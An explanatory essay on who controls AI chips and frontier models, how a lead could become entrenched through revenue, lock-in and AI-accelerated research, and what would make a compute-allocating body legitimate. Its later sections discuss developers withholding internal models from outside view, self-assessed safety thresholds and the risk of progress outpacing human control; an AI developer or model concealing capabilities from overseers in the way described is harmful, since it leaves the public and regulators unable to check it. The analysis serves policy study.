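# Preventing a permanent AI hierarchy: who could share out compute and access, and by what rules

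## Who holds AI computing power and the strongest models

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips. A few American companies own most of those chips, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and developers in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable models. The result is a capability hierarchy, a ranking of companies and countries by the AI they can build or use. Whether that ranking could become permanent, and who might legitimately share out chips or models before it does, depends on politics and law as much as engineering. The answers also depend on some technical facts, and on some figures that are less reliable than they look.

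### Training, running and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or worked problems through it, measures how far the outputs miss, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips at once. After training, the parameters stay fixed and each user request takes only a little computation, though a popular model receives so many requests that their total can rival the computation used in training.

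Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours each one works). Because chips differ, comparisons usually use "H100-equivalents", a unit from Epoch AI, the research group behind most of the estimates in this field. Its public database, *AI Chip Owners*, calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 chip, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

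The unit is crude because a chip's usefulness depends on the job. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute by the ordinary count had grown 2.6-fold.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Developers usually keep its parameters on servers they control and let customers send requests. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once the parameters are public, the developer can no longer choose who uses the model, but users still need chips to run it. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months.

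More compute does not reliably produce a better model. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes this to pruning, deduplication and curation.

### From chip design to the user

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. Five broad layers are enough to show who controls what.

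Nvidia, an American company, dominates AI chip design. Stanford HAI attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to its chips, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest and China's Huawei a small but growing part. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 80%. Google is the most notable rival. Epoch AI estimates that Google's manufacturing partner, Broadcom, shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s and double the compute shipped the quarter before.

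Huawei is much further back. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) finds that Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and that each chip performs worse, so its total compute is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. Other countries cannot easily turn to Huawei as an alternative supplier for now, because it has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

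**Chip manufacture.** Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced manufacturing. An AI chip needs a logic wafer to do the calculating, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. TSMC also controls essentially all of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI reports that all three components have been in tight supply since 2023. Logic fabrication happens about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging about 8 weeks before, so a newcomer that raises money today must wait months for hardware.

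Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (the "hyperscalers") together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent it to other companies, train their own models on it, and use it to run products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI cannot tell which use is largest.

Hyperscaler expansion is also driving capital expenditure on AI (money for chips, buildings and other lasting equipment), which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. The European Union's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has roughly €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. That is about €1 billion a year, or about a thousandth of the global sum, though EuroHPC is only one public programme.

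Most AI computing power also comes from new hardware. If compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, around 60% of it is less than a year old. A company's large share of world compute therefore mostly reflects recent purchases, and it would shrink fast if the company stopped buying.

**Models.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, and Meta and SpaceX (which bought the developer xAI) also train large models. Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A company with one of the world's best models can therefore depend on a competitor for its compute.

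The leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI expects their share to keep growing. In an August 2026 chart, the commentator Dror Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database of notable models. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. The chart covers only the models in that database and provides little information about a country's wider AI industry.

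Most people and firms reach a model through the developer's own app or through a programming interface that lets their software send requests. Amazon, Microsoft and Google host such interfaces for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so a customer who switches models may still be paying the same cloud company. Providers can use their terms of service to decide which research is allowed, how long data is kept and when an account is suspended, and customers have little room to negotiate. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this power "private governance".

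Marciniak argues that the danger is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. He does not treat size as wrong in itself. His article is a narrative review of other people's evidence, so it is stronger support for the mechanism than for any estimate of how often the four conditions occur together.

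### How the countries divide

The most often quoted national shares of AI computing power are about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and under 5% for the European Union. MUFG published all three in February 2026, labelled them estimates for 2025–26, and credited Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The American and Chinese figures are older than that label suggests. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) dates them to April 2025, and Epoch AI gave nearly the same shares for May 2025 from its database of large chip clusters.

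*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) analysed that database and estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, though its authors considered the distribution broadly representative. They also warned that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent it remotely.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a different kind of count, based on customs records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI* page, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, explains that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which leaves a record. The American lead in new hardware is widening, since the same report puts the United States' share of the compute that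 countries acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

China's share depends heavily on how it is measured. 何 reports that it is about 18% by number of chips. By computing power it falls to about 10%, because China relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of American export controls. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to calculate a share of around 11% by electrical power. Smuggling makes all these figures uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's total, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

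The evidence for the European Union's share is weaker. If 72% of compute went to the United States and 10% to China, the EU's share is at most the remaining 18%, which covers every other country. The Europe 2031 forecast gives Europe around 5%, but as a projection for 2031. "About 5%" is best read as a rough estimate from 2025 that nobody has clearly replaced.

National totals also hide the difference between being home to a company and hosting its machines. Liu and Turobov link firms headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. Vietnam shows the reverse, with one position through its firms and four on its territory. A government can tax or regulate a foreign-owned data centre within its borders and put pressure on a home company that operates abroad, but Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection alone amounts to government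 control. The same applies to the US government and the hyperscalers, so the 72% of the world's compute that is in the United States is not all under government control.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI data centres in China, but it has an estimated 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite images. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much computing equipment the buildings could power. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the campus has about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

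The 90% interval for Horinger's computing power is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. A broad search found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China is held back by Huawei's shortage of good chips, since it has plenty of energy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a capital cost of $13.3 billion, but the American sites will have grown by then too.

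### Builders and users

The ranking of who can use the strongest models differs somewhat from the ranking of who builds them, because the leading developers hold models stronger than any they have released. Sometimes release is delayed only while the developer tests the model, adds safeguards and finds enough chips to serve it. In other cases the developer judges the model too dangerous for general release, or prefers to keep it for its own research. Meanwhile its staff can use the model, and a few outside organisations may have access through an access list, but the public cannot use it. Below these groups come paying customers, then people on free services, then people in countries where the developer offers no service.

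A country with no frontier AI developer can still rank high as a user of AI if foreign companies give it access on good terms, but it can suddenly drop several places if one of them changes those terms.

How much a user loses by ranking low is harder to establish. Bianchini and colleagues studied more than five million scientific publications and estimated how often a paper introduces a new term that later work picks up. After adjusting for factors such as authors' affiliations and earlier citations, they put the chance at roughly 5% for papers that used neither AI nor high-performance computing, 7–8% for those that used one, and 16% for those that used both. Countries with more computing capacity also produce more breakthrough papers of this kind. These patterns could arise because access to compute helps discovery, or because talent and money attract both. Bianchini and colleagues say they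 cannot show cause, since strong institutions may simply adopt the tools first, and their data end in 2024.

### When, who and by what rules

Keeping this hierarchy from becoming permanent requires deciding when to act, who may act, and by what rules. The timing depends on when the hierarchy becomes entrenched, meaning that those behind can no longer catch up through ordinary effort, investment or political action. A government that intervenes long before then takes resources from successful firms based on a forecast, but by the time it has proof, the leaders may no longer need its permission.

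A steward is a body that decides who gets scarce compute or model access on behalf of others and not for its own gain. The candidates for this role are the AI companies, the US government, international bodies and coalitions of countries. The main difficulty with each is that it has its own interests in the outcome.

The rules cover what a steward hands out and who gets a chance to compete. Measured allocation means dividing compute or model access in counted amounts under stated rules, rather than by price or favour alone. A protected entrant is a newcomer that receives reserved resources or guaranteed terms for a limited time so that it can compete with established developers. No single proposal covers timing, authority and rules. Some designs are untested proposals for AI, some are programmes already in use, and others are precedents from other fields, where the scarce resource behaved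 differently from chips or models.

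## How a temporary lead could become permanent

A lead of a few months becomes permanent only if being ahead helps the leaders pull further ahead, by more than their followers can make up through copying, spending or politics. This could happen if leaders spend their revenue on compute to build better models, use AI to speed up research on the next AI, or withhold their best models from rivals, or if customers and governments come to depend on them. There is now good evidence that AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies. The evidence that the gap between leaders and followers is widening is much weaker, and some evidence suggests it is narrowing.

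### Revenue buys compute

In the commercial loop, a developer sells access to a model and spends the revenue on chips, along with the investment that revenue attracts. The extra chips let it serve more customers and train a better model, which brings in more revenue. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 he covers, it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

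Growth like this widens a lead only if each unit of compute brings in more new compute for a large developer than for a small one, because a follower's revenue can grow too. In a toy model, two developers start with compute of 2 and 1, and a developer with compute C adds C^a in each period. After one period the leader has 2 + 2^a and the follower has 1 + 1 = 2.

Suppose one developer has 2 units and another has 1, and each period they both add their current amount raised to the power a. If a = 1, both double, to 4 and 2, and the ratio stays at 2. If a = 1.5, the leader adds about 2.8 units and ends up with 4.8, while the other developer still reaches 2, so the ratio rises to about 2.4. If a = 0.5, the leader adds only about 1.4 units and the ratio falls to about 1.7. Over the next few periods, the ratio keeps rising if a = 1.5 and keeps falling if a = 0.5.

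| Leader's compute divided by follower's | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After 1 period | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| After 2 periods | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| After 3 periods | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

In every column, though, the follower is exactly one period behind. It reaches 2, where the leader started, and then repeats the leader's path. A constant delay can therefore occur with a ratio that is shrinking, steady or growing fast. The absolute gap can also mislead. With a = 0.5, it grows from 1 to about 2.3 over three periods, even though the ratio is shrinking.

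The real exponent is unknown and could be above or below 1. Large buyers can reserve scarce memory and packaging before small ones, which pushes it up. Rivals cut prices and the most eager customers sign up first, which pushes it down. Revenue growth gives some support to the lower values, at least among the leaders. Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while Anthropic's, which started out much smaller, has been growing about 10-fold. But both companies are pulling away from firms with no frontier model to sell, so the loop could still shut out everyone else even if the order at the top keeps changing.

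Cheap open-weight models weaken the loop by reducing what the leaders can charge. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. They also report that Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. That is twice the volume of OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March. If enough customers switch to open-weight models, the leaders lose the margins that pay for their next chips. Google and Meta are less exposed than OpenAI or Anthropic because they can also pay for chips with revenue from search and advertising.

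### Dependence and lock-in

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) is the classic account of how a small early advantage can become lasting. In his model, two technologies compete for adopters who arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each adopter's payoff from a technology has a fixed part, which depends on taste, and a part that grows with the number of its earlier adopters. The second part represents benefits that build up with use, such as engineering experience, compatible products and trained workers.

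Suppose each adopter gets an extra payoff of d from the technology they prefer, plus r for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose. Someone who prefers A will switch to B once B leads by more than d/r adopters. With d = 10 and r = 1, everyone chooses the technology they prefer until one technology leads by 11. Up to that point, the lead rises and falls at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin flips. After it, even people who prefer the other technology choose the leader, so the lead can only grow. Reaching a lead of 11 takes 121 adoptions on average.

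Arthur proved that under these increasing returns, one technology eventually takes all new adopters with probability 1. Without increasing returns (r = 0), the shares settle near one half each. The winner depends on the order in which adopters arrive, so nobody can know at the start which technology will win, and it may be the worse one.

With the same numbers, anyone who wants to keep the losing technology in use needs a larger subsidy the longer they wait. Just after lock-in, at a lead of 11, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 is enough to persuade an adopter who prefers the losing technology to choose it. At a lead of 100, the subsidy has to exceed 90. Before lock-in, no subsidy is necessary, but nobody can yet tell which technology will need one.

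Arthur's critics doubt that lock-in to an inferior product is common. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the favourite example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little reliable evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. They argued more generally that when an alternative is much better, somebody can make money by organising the switch.

Adopters in Arthur's model choose once, while a company that uses AI can send its requests to another AI model next month, which helps the critics' case. Lock-in then depends mostly on the cost of switching, which can build up gradually. A company first writes its software and instructions around one developer's model. Then it gives the developer's agents access to its files and internal systems. Later it stops hiring people for the work the agents do, so leaving the developer would mean rebuilding a department.

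A government can become dependent in the same way, with more at stake. If it relies on a company's models to defend its networks or run its public services, and no longer employs people who could do the work without them, it will hesitate to regulate or tax a supplier it cannot replace. This makes it harder for others to catch up through government action as well as through commercial competition.

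Good measurements of dependence are scarce. OpenAI surveyed 101 people about their use of its strongest agents, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Answers to a hypothetical question at an AI company are weak evidence about hospitals or ministries, but they suggest that the people who use the best agents most already value access to them highly.

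### AI that speeds up AI research

Better models also help a developer build the next model sooner. They write code, run experiments and check results, so researchers find improvements faster. Unlike the commercial loop, this one doesn't need customers, so it can run entirely inside a company.

The most detailed outside study of accelerating AI research and development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about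 fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the assessment.

The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

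METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

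A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out step by step. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old growth and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's range is two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.
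2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output depends on the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra ends up at roughly tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, which is close to the calculated figure. But the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that output grows with the square root of labour. If output depended on labour to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold gain in algorithms would need less than five times the labour. Cotra's figure matters for entrenchment because she thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. If she is right, a rich newcomer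 cannot make up for weaker models with more staff.

OpenAI measures the loop differently, by counting how often its agents finish the work researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the gain. The results vary a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

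OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

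METR's figures on public models show a similar pattern. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

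Judgement is improving less evenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* used other data and reached a compatible result. It found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers can train models on huge numbers of graded attempts in these fields because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for a choice of research direction.

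The loop could also run into a shortage of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the METR findings greatly strengthen the case for the first link. They also rule out the strongest claims that a lack of compute for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra labour, since progress has already doubled without hitting that limit. He still finds it plausible that a lack of compute will hold back progress later, particularly if some algorithms can only be discovered by training at very large scale.

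Who could become entrenched also depends on what limits AI research. If the limit is experiments, whoever has the most chips has the advantage, and dividing up compute would help newcomers. If the limit is research labour, whoever has the best models has the advantage, and a newcomer with plenty of chips but no access to those models would still fall behind.

None of these studies compares a leader's speed-up with a follower's. Followers also use AI for research, and one that relies on last quarter's public models should get roughly last quarter's speed-up. The loop therefore widens the gap only if the leaders' private models are considerably more useful for research than anything the follower can rent or download.

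### What a three-month lag means

The visible gap between open-weight and proprietary models is small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

A 93-day lag matters more when the leaders are improving faster. If capability doubles every T months, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable as a developer L months behind. With a 3-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader is about 1.8 times as capable. If progress became three times as fast, so that capability doubled every 1.2 months, the same lag would make the leader about 5.7 times as capable.

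If the leader's model can manage 27-hour tasks, the follower's would manage tasks of about 15 hours in the slower case and under 5 hours in the faster one. To keep the ratio at 1.8 in the faster case, the follower would have to cut its lag from three months to one. Like the compute model, this is an illustration. It assumes steady doubling, and no one knows whether the doubling time will ever fall to 1.2 months.

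Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to put numbers into the same formula. Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months and that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. That gives the ratio it reports, 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. It also estimated that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, so they were catching up over the period covered. Mozilla campaigns for open software and has an interest in that conclusion, but Raschka's later estimate of a shorter lag is consistent with it. Cloutier and colleagues warn that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of models, so relying on a single set of tests can distort the history of the gap in any such comparison.

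The top developers are also close together. In the September 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduces, closed models held the first four places and open models the next four. The best open model was only three points behind the leader, so the four closed models were within three points of one another. A single release can overturn a lead this narrow, but four close rivals can still keep others out.

All of these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released, so a follower three months behind the best public model may be much further behind the best model in existence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could show progress that jumped once and then continued at its old rate, and that the acceleration only becomes clear when METR's chart includes Anthropic's internal models. He also quotes the forecaster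 Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do.

Withholding a model slows rivals because they cannot use it for their own research, train their models on its outputs, or study it to learn which approaches work. Developers also withhold knowledge. Anthropic, for example, described its redactions to the METR report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

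However, a developer that keeps a model to itself gives up the revenue from selling it. A company that relies on revenue to buy its next chips can only afford to hold back its best model if the benefit to its research is worth more than the lost sales, or if it can sell access to a few selected customers. As long as AI research needs a lot of human help, competition for customers is a strong reason to release, but that reason weakens as internal use becomes more valuable.

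Secrets also leak. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Such theft would be a dangerous way for a lead to end, but its likelihood is a reason to doubt that secrecy alone could make a lead permanent.

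### Whether institutions slow it down

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the METR and Epoch AI results.

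On this view, a lead in capability turns into economic or political power slowly. A hospital that buys a better model still has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulator. By then, a rival may offer an equally good model. Followers and governments would have years to respond, and much of the useful work would be reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

The argument is strongest for the mechanisms that depend on people outside the AI companies. Revenue depends on customers adopting AI, and customers come to depend on AI only as fast as they reorganise around it. The argument is weaker for AI research, because the leading companies make and use their own research agents and can reorganise without waiting for anyone else. They still need chips, electricity and buildings from outside, so much depends on Davidson's question of whether compute becomes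 the bottleneck. If it does, factories and power grids will limit the leaders as they limit everyone else. Otherwise, a company could gain a large lead in capability before most institutions have finished adopting the previous generation of models.

### When to act

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer early on, when people know least about its effects. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing course is slow and expensive. Arthur's subsidy is a numerical example of this dilemma, since it is cheapest before anyone can tell who needs it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available, so that mistakes do less damage. For AI, that favours measures such as reserving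 some compute for newcomers, which a government can expand or cancel, over breaking up a company because of a forecast.

Forecasts of AI progress have changed quickly. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model that Lifland and colleagues use gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. They now read METR's results as implying that speedup by that date. All of them forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. If policymakers wait for forecasters to agree, they could easily still be waiting when such an AI arrives.

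With AI, companies already have some of the missing knowledge but the public does not, a complication that Collingridge did not emphasise. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. When a company sets and checks its own threshold, the warning may come late, and outsiders depend on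 the company to tell them.

Several observable signs would suggest that the chance to act is closing. No single sign is decisive, and the warning levels below are judgements rather than established limits.

| Sign | Reading in late 2026 | What would be a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best open-weight model | 93 days (Raschka) | The lag holds steady or grows while the leaders' doubling time falls |
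| Gap between internal and public models | No regular public figure | Developers use their best models internally for longer before release |
| Speed-up of AI progress due to AI | About 1.7-fold at Anthropic (Lifland and colleagues, from METR's data) | It keeps rising at one or two companies and not at others |
| Share of research work that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February (The Rundown AI) | It passes half while rivals have access only to much weaker models |
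| Changes of order at the top | Anthropic growing faster than OpenAI (Todd) | The order stops changing and no newcomer reaches the leading group |
| Ease of switching | Heavy use of cheaper open models (Cloutier and colleagues) | Customers stay after large price rises or worse terms |
| Outside access to evidence | METR saw internal data but could not publish most of the key evidence | Companies stop admitting outside evaluators |

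The figure for the share of research that AI leads is less reliable than it looks. The index counts tasks in which Claude, Anthropic's model, did most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Internal models are a bigger problem, because a developer could use them to build a decisive lead that no public measure would show. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, which would at least let some elected officials see it.

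Even if people saw the signs, acting on them would still be a problem. In a joint statement reproduced in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, leaders of several AI companies warn that progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that society may need the option to buy time. They also acknowledge that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

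## What would make a steward neutral and legitimate

Who may intervene is a separate question from when to intervene. A steward that gives chips or model access to one company and refuses another imposes a loss on people who may never have agreed to its authority. If the steward is legitimate, those people have a reason to comply anyway. Political theorists have mostly studied what legitimacy requires of governments and international organisations, but their answers also suggest tests for a body that would share out AI resources.

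### Where legitimacy comes from

A steward needs two kinds of legitimacy, which Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is normatively legitimate if it has the right to rule, and sociologically legitimate if people widely believe that it does. A steward without the right to rule is just another powerful organisation, and if the public didn't believe it had that right, it would have to force through every decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the sociological sense and points out that good performance does not guarantee it. Social media gave people far more ways to publish, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should control who gets seen and heard.

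Legitimacy requires less than justice. People disagree about how to divide compute fairly, and if each person supported only a steward that matched their idea of fairness, no steward would have enough support to work.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states to be legitimate. It must also avoid persistent serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and live up to its own rules and goals. Outsiders must have enough information to check all this and to challenge the goals themselves. Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler standards. Requiring the consent of every state would give dictatorships a veto. The consent of democratic states is worth more, but it is not enough on its own, because a weak country may join only to avoid the harm of being left out, and people outside those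 democracies still get no say. A worldwide democracy would need a global public and institutions that do not exist.

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes two sources of legitimacy, participation and results. Participation makes decisions legitimate when they express what the governed want, and results do so when decisions solve problems people cannot solve alone, without sacrificing minorities or enriching officeholders. The two can conflict. For example, requiring everyone to agree gives participation full weight but lets a single objector block any solution. In a later essay, Scharpf wrote that he would now give results priority, because solving such problems is the basic justification for authority. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds a third source, the openness and accountability of the process that turns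 participation into results.

### Six tests

Many of the bodies in these theories mainly make general rules. A compute steward would also hand out a resource that its recipients compete for, so its own stake in that competition matters more. Six tests follow.

1. **A lawful mandate.** Someone with public authority must have given the steward its job and must be able to take it back. Independent central banks generally pass. Scharpf (2006), in *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, notes that legislation sets their purposes and means, and that a legislature can reverse their choices or end their independence. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, fails. It has a charter and publishes reasoned opinions, but Abiri argues that such procedures can only justify how Meta moderates speech. They cannot explain why Meta should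 have that power.

2. **No stake in who wins.** The steward must not gain when a particular applicant succeeds. US federal judges pass in principle, because the law bars them from a case if they own even one share in a company that is a party to it. The UN's former Commission on Human Rights failed. Its members included governments notorious for abuses, and Libya chaired it in 2003. A cloud company that rents chips to developers while training its own models has a similar conflict of interest.

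3. **Real control over something scarce.** Applicants have to need what the steward can withhold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that countries without a certified system of AI regulation should be unable to import advanced chips. This untested design would pass for as long as a few suppliers make all the best chips. A licensing board for an open-weight model would fail, since an applicant it turned down could run a copy they had already downloaded.

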